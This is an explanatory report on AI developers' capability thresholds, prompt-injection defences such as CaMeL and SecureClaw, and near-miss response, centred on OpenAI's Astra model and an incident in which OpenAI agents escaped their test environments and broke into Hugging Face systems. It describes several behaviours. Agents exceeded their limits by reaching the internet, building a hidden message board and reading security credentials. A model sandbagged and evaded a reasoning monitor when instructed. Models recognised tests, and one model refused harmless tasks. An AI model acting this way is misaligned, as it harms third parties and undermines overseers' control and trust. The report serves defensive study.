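The last row allows for a jump as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and it shows the limits of the method. Frontier models in 2026 were already so far above a warning level of one hour that every new model would set it off, so the warning would no longer help the developer decide when to start work on safeguards. It would be better for the developer to start that work without waiting for a warning, so that the calculation no longer has to include building time. OpenAI did something close to this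 in December 2025. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

Hidden progress is the hardest of the three delays to estimate. Developers reduce it by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. They can also count refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper estimate. Counting refusals this way can put a model over a threshold it would otherwise fall below. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got 63% on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but 90% with refusals counted as correct, against an indicative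 threshold of 80%.

A model might also hide its ability on purpose. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate wrong answers from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they do not show that it would underperform by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, so a developer cannot safely assume that the hidden part of the margin is small.

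The stopping rule matters most when the margin has already run out. Suppose the developer in the example has neglected its tests and then finds that its model has a measured ability of 16 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, measured ability would reach 40 hours in 5.3 months, but true ability would reach that level in 3.3 months. The safeguards take 4 months, so the developer has to hold back further progress for about three weeks.

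### The Astra designation

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical in any category. OpenAI sets two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, meaning systems with strong protections against attack, and turn them into working exploits without human help.
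- It can devise and carry out a complete new strategy for attacking hardened targets, starting from only a broad goal.

Both conditions date from the December 2023 draft framework, when no model was close to meeting them. The second has not changed. The first originally required OpenAI to find that a model could do this "across all software projects", which no test could have shown. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the draft but thought its Critical thresholds seemed too high. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made the condition easier to meet and so more protective.

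On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and test results from the previous few days. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new standard.

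The formal designation came on 1 September. Part of the evidence was Astra's score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. But the conditions concern unknown flaws in real systems, so the expert-led trials mattered more. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Within 12 hours in a separate trial, Astra found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

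Outside testers had more mixed results. Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

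Even if all these results are accurate, one could doubt that Astra met the first condition, because the framework does not define "hardened" or specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI chose the cautious reading, as a developer should when a threshold is unclear. Under the 2023 wording, the same evidence would have fallen well short of the first condition. The UK AI Security Institute later found that Astra solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which is more relevant to the second condition.

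### What OpenAI required before release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. OpenAI had decided that its safeguards must protect against a malicious user attacking hardened systems with the model, and against the model attacking them without permission.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added classifiers that can interrupt a harmful answer, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to vetted defenders. On a set of cyber jailbreaks built to beat earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards, compared with 92% under the access given to vetted defenders. Four outside red teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The company's own automated searches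 did find new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and it added protections against them.

The evidence about unauthorised action is harder to assess. Astra never attacked the decoy targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had often gone after, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. As a second line of defence, OpenAI uses another system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. But this monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may be over before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

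### What the early threshold settled

Because the definition already existed, OpenAI didn't have to start by debating what would count as dangerous. It could act on a suspicion within days, and outsiders could compare its decision with the published definition. OpenAI would probably have strengthened its safeguards somewhat even without the threshold, since it cited the Hugging Face incident as well as Astra as a reason for doing so.

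The "then" half of the commitment was much less complete. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed only to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards and ways to measure them were all for the High level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra.

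OpenAI therefore had to work out much of its Critical standard after it already had the model. In one example scenario from the 2023 draft, staff discover a better prompting technique, forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and stop its training until safeguards are ready. About six months did pass between the first High model and the August announcement. The 2025 framework committed OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but it set no number for that warning level. If the rule had been tied to a test score, the company could have known when to start on the Critical standard.

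The text also did not specify what should happen while a model might be Critical but nobody had confirmed it. OpenAI paused some work, including certain training runs, and continued the rest under tighter controls. That may have been reasonable, but a stricter reader could have taken "halt further development" to mean pausing all the work.

The test for release had become less definite too. Under the 2023 draft, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "medium", which for a Critical model meant a drop of two levels. Under the 2025 version, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. The full report on Astra's safeguards is private, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, what refusal rate would have been too low.

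### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. This is closer to OpenAI's definition of "High" than of "Critical", so readers cannot compare the two companies' announcements by the word "critical" alone.

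When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before release. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models whose advanced AI research abilities might speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI applies its Critical level during development in every category it tracks.

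In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. These could also work as warning levels, which give earlier notice of severe harm, but a tracked level may mark a lesser harm that matters in its own right. The company also runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disagreed about which abilities need a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues describe such manipulation as the power to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm.

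### Objections to capability thresholds

Critics often object to words like "substantially" because nobody can measure them directly. OpenAI's High level for biology also requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021, but OpenAI does not say how much assistance is meaningful. In practice, it uses four written tests, with thresholds taken from the scores of human experts. After adjustment for refusals, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. Even a perfect score would not show that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

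Studies that compare novices working with and without a model can directly measure how much it helps them, and OpenAI says such studies may still change its view of Astra. For now, OpenAI treats Astra as High. A vague threshold can still protect people if the developer treats doubtful cases as exceeding it, but the decision then depends on how cautious the developer's leaders are.

Thresholds can be worded more exactly, but the warning may then come later. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model is Critical for AI research if it makes one model generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anyone with the dates could check this, but only after the acceleration had lasted for months. OpenAI calls this definition a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier but vaguer sign, a research agent better than any human scientist.

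Even a well-chosen test can stop being useful when a developer needs it. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity, because models were scoring too well for the results to be informative. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting. When scores are that high, a developer can tell that a model has passed the level but not by how far. Some of the score may also come from memory. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that.

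Trials on real software, like the ones with the browser and the operating system, avoid the ceiling, but they take days of specialists' time and produce few results, so they are a poor way to follow a trend. A developer can reduce the problem by introducing harder tests while the old ones still separate good models from weak ones. OpenAI has done this in biology, where it added three new tests for the Critical level to an existing one. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On the existing test, which involves predicting how well altered viruses will package their genetic material, the threshold is 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528, almost the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves room to see improvement, although OpenAI admits that the new thresholds were difficult to set and partly reflect a survey of 14 outside experts.

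A more basic objection is that ability is a poor proxy for harm, which also depends on who can use a model, how well the targets defend themselves and what the model tends to do. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at hacking than Astra but more likely to attack a decoy. A model other than Astra broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had never designated that model Critical.

The main argument for basing thresholds on a model's ability is that good behaviour is harder to establish. A model may act differently when it recognises a test. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of such recognition in 8.8% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A thief could also retrain a well-behaved model to misbehave, but could not easily give a weak model new abilities. Ability is therefore a sensible basis for deciding when to prepare, but being below the threshold does not show that a model is harmless.

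A threshold based on ability also doesn't reflect what other models have already made possible. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The availability of similar models elsewhere is a real concern in cybersecurity, where open-weight models are only months behind, but the exception also gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to lower its standards.

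The exact position of a threshold matters less if developers apply basic containment and monitoring to any capable agent and save the most expensive measures for models above the threshold. OpenAI has moved in this direction since the Hugging Face incident. Constantin reports that the company now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High.

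## Building defences that do not depend on knowing the attack

A developer can protect an AI agent by teaching a filter to recognise attacks, or by limiting the agent so that even a successful attack achieves little. A filter for prompt injection learns from many examples of malicious text and blocks new text that resembles them. A limit needs no examples, because the people who set it only have to know which outcome they want to prevent. For instance, nobody can trick a customer service agent into issuing a refund if it has no means of doing so. This makes limits much better suited to unobserved risks, especially familiar harms caused in unfamiliar ways.

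Defences tested only on known attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, as Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026). In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that filters make attacks harder but offer no guarantees. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will work to find the other 1%.

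### Limiting what an attack can achieve

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a rule for agents that read untrusted text, meaning anything an outsider might have written, such as a web page or an email. The text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once the agent has read it. Developers can come close to meeting this rule with a few limits, most of which are older than language models.

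The strictest defence of this kind is to let an agent take only the actions on a fixed list. A customer service agent, for example, might be able to send a customer a link to their last order or point them to the password settings. The results of these actions never go back to the agent, so text in the results cannot influence it. The agent cannot take any action missing from the list, including those nobody thought to forbid. The drawback is that it also can't help with requests the list's designers did not foresee.

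Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its present task requires. An agent that summarises a calendar needs to read it but not to delete appointments. In a simple version, the agent picks its tools before it reads anything from outside, and the system switches off the rest. The tools it keeps are still a risk, since an agent that has to send email for its user could also send it for an attacker.

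Isolation confines the damage to one compartment. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accountants. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate copy of the model read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than get itself included. On a larger scale, a developer can test a model on machines that have no connection to anything valuable. But many barriers are themselves software, and a model as good at finding flaws as OpenAI's Astra may find one in the barrier. For a model like that, leaving the machines physically unconnected is safer than using software to block a connection.

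Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data is harder, because a language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words. Willison notes that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while treating the other part only as data. Some designers therefore give the two parts to different models.

Limits on rate and scale reduce the harm from an attack that succeeds. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the servers that hold them can send out no more than 20 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would take 100 days, whether the thief was a hacker, an employee or the model itself. A thief could shorten this by compressing the files, or avoid the limit by finding another way out. Still, defenders can set the limit without knowing how a thief would get in, and it gives staff time to notice the theft.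 Similarly, if an agent can spend at most $500 a day and nobody notices a fraud for three days, the loss cannot exceed $1,500.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that separates instructions from data. CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split an agent into two models. The privileged model plans the work and sees only the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

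Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the reminder there. The program is complete before any model reads the email, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it. An instruction in the email to forward the user's inbox to a stranger might fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The program has no step for forwarding an inbox, and nothing in the email can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity.

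An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore attaches a tag, called a capability, to every piece of data. The tag records where the data came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's tag. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against policies that the user or the company has written. A policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for all others.

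With the right policies, CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add an action to the plan or send data to somebody who should not have it. It does not guarantee that the data is true, so a malicious document can still produce a false summary, which the agent will deliver to the right person. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because somebody has to write and update the policies.

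### How much work CaMeL gets done

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) later ran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone and found a larger loss. With policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the checks off.

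*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without any policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Adding CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the agent had to fix its program in advance, and it sometimes learns that it needs another step only when it sees a tool's output.

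These studies used different models, tasks and settings, so they don't give a single estimate of the loss from the design. The loss from advance planning will probably keep shrinking as models get better at anticipating what they might find, but the loss from policies may not, because some tasks require moving data in ways that a sensible policy forbids.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. Suppose a program starts with the word "rich" and changes it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never tags the word as secret. Anyone who reads "rich" still learns that the balance is high. To rule out flaws like this, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its tags follow secret and untrusted data everywhere.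 An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, planning first would generally stop the attack even without tags, because the attack needed an action that no reasonable plan for the user's task would contain.

Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file, so sending money to the attacker followed the user's instructions. Software that tracks the origin of data cannot tell a false bill from a real one, so it can only stop the attack by refusing to pay any bill it reads in a file, including legitimate ones. Garby and colleagues point out that several independent systems fail in the same kind of case, so this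 is probably a limit of the whole approach.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap when agents give work to other agents. They built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages and a third coordinates them, with CaMeL protecting each one. The coordinator included text from the database in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in them as a trusted request. A malicious database entry could therefore change the messaging agent's plan, even though each agent was secure on its own.

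Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On AgentDojo tasks adapted for teams of agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channels. There were 949 attacks per model, so by the rule of three the true rate for any one model could be as high as 0.3%. The argument that untrusted text has no route into the instructions is a better reason for confidence than these results, but it covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy. The software also inherits the tagging flaw that Garby and colleagues described.

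CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer, or that it must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. The software checks the whole plan before anything runs. If it finds a possible violation, it sends the planning model the sequence of steps that would cause it and prompts the model for a better plan. This avoids discovering the problem halfway through, although the check can also reject a safe plan.

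The approach is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write a program that covers everything the agent might see, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models that can look at the screen before each step. An attacker still cannot add an action, but a misleading image can push the agent into a branch already in the program.

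### Limits that hold even if the model is hostile

CaMeL depends on the privileged model to write an honest plan. That is reasonable when the threat is text from an outsider, but a framework for frontier models also has to cover a model that works around its restrictions on its own. SecureClaw (Ma and Schmid, 2026) comes closer to meeting this requirement because it treats the whole agent as a possible adversary.

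Ma and Schmid give the example of an agent that must send an invoice to a manager for approval. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent can propose sending the invoice but cannot send it. A policy engine approves or rejects the exact request, including the recipient, and a separate program called the executor sends the email. If the agent changes the recipient after the policy engine has approved the request, the new request doesn't match the approved one and the executor refuses it.

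In tests with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, 0.64% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, compared with 31% against an undefended agent. SecureClaw completed 61% of ordinary tasks, while the undefended agent completed 70%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that SecureClaw survives an attack on the gateway or the executor. A policy that is too broad will also still approve harmful requests. A developer using this design has to protect those few components extremely well, but that is at least easier than predicting everything a model might try.

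### Training for failures nobody foresaw

Developers can also try to make the model itself more robust, usually through adversarial training, in which they generate attacks and train the model to withstand them. But the model may learn to resist only those attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on distortions not used in training, such as artificial fog and snow, and found that existing defences gave little protection.

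Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They disturbed the model's internal representations during training and taught it to behave well anyway, instead of searching for harmful inputs. Many different inputs can lead to similar internal states, so this may protect against inputs that nobody has thought of. In tests on images and text, the method usually improved both resistance to new attacks and ordinary performance, compared with standard adversarial training. This experimental tendency is far weaker than the kind of guarantee CaMeL offers.

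Newer models resist attacks better. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their adapted AgentDojo tests with no outside defence, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But AgentDojo has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models on similar attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's result to mean that it is robust in general, because a large public competition in 2026 found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested.

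Evidence that protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks is weak. Foerster and colleagues describe a 2025 defence for screen-operating agents that learns from examples of attacks and fails on new ones. In Ma and Schmid's tests, a defence called DRIFT let through 2.4% of attacks on AgentDojo but 88% on another benchmark. The second benchmark was also much harder for undefended agents, but a developer that had seen only the first result would have badly overestimated its protection. Training is worth using as one of several layers of defence, particularly against harms that involve no tools, but developers should not assume it will work against attacks unlike those they have tested.

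### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has three layers of defence and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three at once. If $c$ is the chance of the shared weakness and $m$ is the share that each layer otherwise misses, the total is

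$$P = c + (1-c)\,m^3 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5.1%. The shared weakness makes the defence about 50 times worse and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. This also determines which improvements are worth paying for.

| Defence | Share of attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a 5% chance of a shared weakness | 5.1% |
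| The same, plus a fourth layer with that weakness | 5.0% |
| The same three, but each misses only 1% | 5.0% |
| The same three, with the chance of a shared weakness halved | 2.6% |
| One of the three replaced by a layer without the weakness that misses 30% | 1.8% |
| One of the three replaced by a layer without the weakness that misses 10% | 0.6% |

Replacing one layer with another that is three times worse but fails for a different reason cuts the risk by almost two thirds, while making every layer ten times better hardly reduces it.

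The 5% can mean two different things. One attack in twenty may happen to exploit the shared weakness, or there may be a 5% chance that the weakness exists at all. The average is the same, but the second case is more dangerous because, if the weakness exists, the defence will look excellent until an attacker finds it and can then use it every time.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a defence that rarely fails. An attacker who gets through 0.1% of the time and can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Capping attempts at ten reduces this to 1%, so a rate limit makes the other layers more valuable.

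Ee and colleagues quote the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of defence in depth, under which layers must be independent as well as numerous. The bomb at Goldsboro had plenty of layers, but the break-up of one aircraft defeated two of them. To choose layers, a developer can ask, for each pair, what single event would defeat both. If the agent, the filter and the monitor all run on the same model, one oddly worded sentence may defeat all three. Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared a page's appearance with its underlying code and with a model's reading of it. An attacker who controlled part of the page could make all three agree.

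A better combination of defences might be a model trained to refuse, a permission check in ordinary software and a cap on outgoing data in the network equipment. Unusual wording might get past the model, a badly written rule might defeat the permission check, and a forgotten connection might bypass the cap, but it is hard to think of one mistake that would defeat all three. Someone with an administrator's password for every system could disable them all, so different people should control the layers.

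Ma and Schmid's results show why layers should also cover different harms. Faramesh, one of the defences they tested, stopped all 2,000 attacks in a benchmark of harmful actions. In a benchmark of data leaks, the agent using Faramesh exposed protected data in 94% of cases, the same rate as with no defence. SecureClaw, which controls what the agent can read as well as what it can do, reduced the rate to 3%.

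### What these defences cost

All of these defences make agents less useful, including the ones that only recognise attacks. In Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, two filters cut ordinary task completion by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters, because the model has to write a program where an ordinary agent would just pick a tool.

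Trained caution can also block legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, with no attack under way. The researchers suspect that the model associated the tasks with a well-known security benchmark. If so, it might refuse less in real use. A company that didn't know this could easily mistake the refusals for safety.

These defences also require work from people, which is easier to overlook. Someone has to write the policies and, for CaMeL, describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. Users have to approve anything the policies leave open, and those who see constant requests start to approve them without reading. Approval steps are also less reliable than they seem when the user is tired. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

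Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they conclude that developers should build agents for particular jobs. This is good advice for a bank or a hospital, which knows what its agent is for, but it is harder to follow for a frontier developer, whose main product is a general-purpose model. The frontier developer can still strictly limit the agents it runs internally, where it knows the tasks and a failure could expose the weights. For customers, it can make narrow permissions the default and let them add access as they need it.

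Limiting what a model can access does not prevent every harm. A chatbot without tools can still persuade a user to send money to a fraudster or believe something false, because it has to be allowed to converse. It can also give correct information to someone who plans to misuse it. Even a fully isolated model has to report its results to somebody, and it might persuade that person to relax the restrictions. A developer can reduce these harms by training the model, restricting who can use it, and requiring a second person to approve any change to its containment. Only the approval requirement works without somebody first recognising a dangerous request or user.

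## Learning from near misses and responding in time

Limits on what a model can do will sometimes fail, and the first failures are often small. A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have led to serious harm. Near misses are especially useful against unobserved risks because they give a developer evidence from its own systems before a disaster.

The United States began collecting reports of aviation near misses nationally after a crash that one airline could have helped another avoid. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed high ground. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own errors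 in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so they do not have to report to the regulator that could punish them.

AI developers have no comparable industry-wide system. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said in September 2026 that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

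### What to record and what to ask

A useful record describes what the model was supposed to do, what it did instead, how somebody noticed, and what kept the damage small. It also lists when each decision was made, who made it, and what that person knew, because people remember these details differently once they know the outcome. Staff should use the same words for the same kind of lapse, or a search for earlier cases will miss them.

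Investigators can then change one condition at a time to work out what would have made the event serious. In one case that Fried and Sabin describe, OpenAI agents were told to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it. If the workbook had contained medical records, the upload would have been a serious breach. A safeguard was in place if the agents had no access to such records, but if they had access and did not need it, the developer was lucky and should respond as though the breach had happened.

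*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not, apparently because they counted a narrow escape as a success.

The procedure also has to specify who may stop work. Anyone on call should be able to stop a run without permission, because stopping usually loses a few hours of work, while waiting for a manager may lead to much greater losses. Restarting should require approval from someone outside the team that wants the results. Since September, any OpenAI employee has been able to flag suspected misbehaviour for review, which is useful but does not by itself stop a run.

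### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a test of the models' hacking ability. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for ways to pass the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

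Hindsight makes these decisions easy to fault, so a fairer test is whether someone could have written a rule before May, without knowing what was coming, that would have changed them.

OpenAI intended agents in many of its training runs to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one agent used an internal service that supplied software packages to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but the people who led the response in July did not know how significant the problems were.

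A good procedure would have sent both observations to a central register, because the behavior in each broke a limit that OpenAI had set for those runs. Someone would then have asked what could make them serious, and the obvious answer was that agents with internet access can affect other people's systems. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents in an unrelated run had already done so that month, using leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. It is less clear that OpenAI should have stopped training in May, because models often take shortcuts and a stray note in a software store would have looked trivial to most engineers.

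The alert on 27 June was a much clearer warning. A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test. They also found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Their advice is understandable, since people who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, but OpenAI's own network was not the target. A rule to stop the run after any action outside the assigned target would have required no foresight, and following it would have delayed one evaluation. The rule might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could have fixed the immediate problem and restarted, as it did in early July.

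Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused the software service to go offline. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they had found, then told the supplier about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The team found a flaw, closed it and rebuilt the service within two days, which was a fairly good response by the usual standards of computer security. But it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and on 8 July the agents were back on the internet. A good procedure would have required an explanation of why the agents had behaved this way, and a red team to try to escape the rebuilt environment, before anyone approved a restart. It would also have given the same person the June and July records. Responders knew about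 the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its importance.

OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening. Its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its August system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring techniques.

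Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. A good register of near misses might have led someone to also ask whether OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and by the next day its staff had connected the two events and notified Hugging Face.

Stopping everything took longer. A developer can only shut down the copies of a model it knows are running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

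The agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A near-miss review should examine whether the agents could have used those credentials to stop the tool from raising alerts.

Besides improving network security, developers can reduce the pressure on agents to finish impossible tasks by removing broken tasks and rewarding a model for stopping safely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents kept looking for ways to finish work that may have been impossible. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop safely.

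### The pause and the second escape

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and that run was still on hold on 26 August. In the meantime, the company put model-written code into more isolated environments with two independent layers of network control, so that breaking one layer would not be enough to get out.

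OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which increases the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

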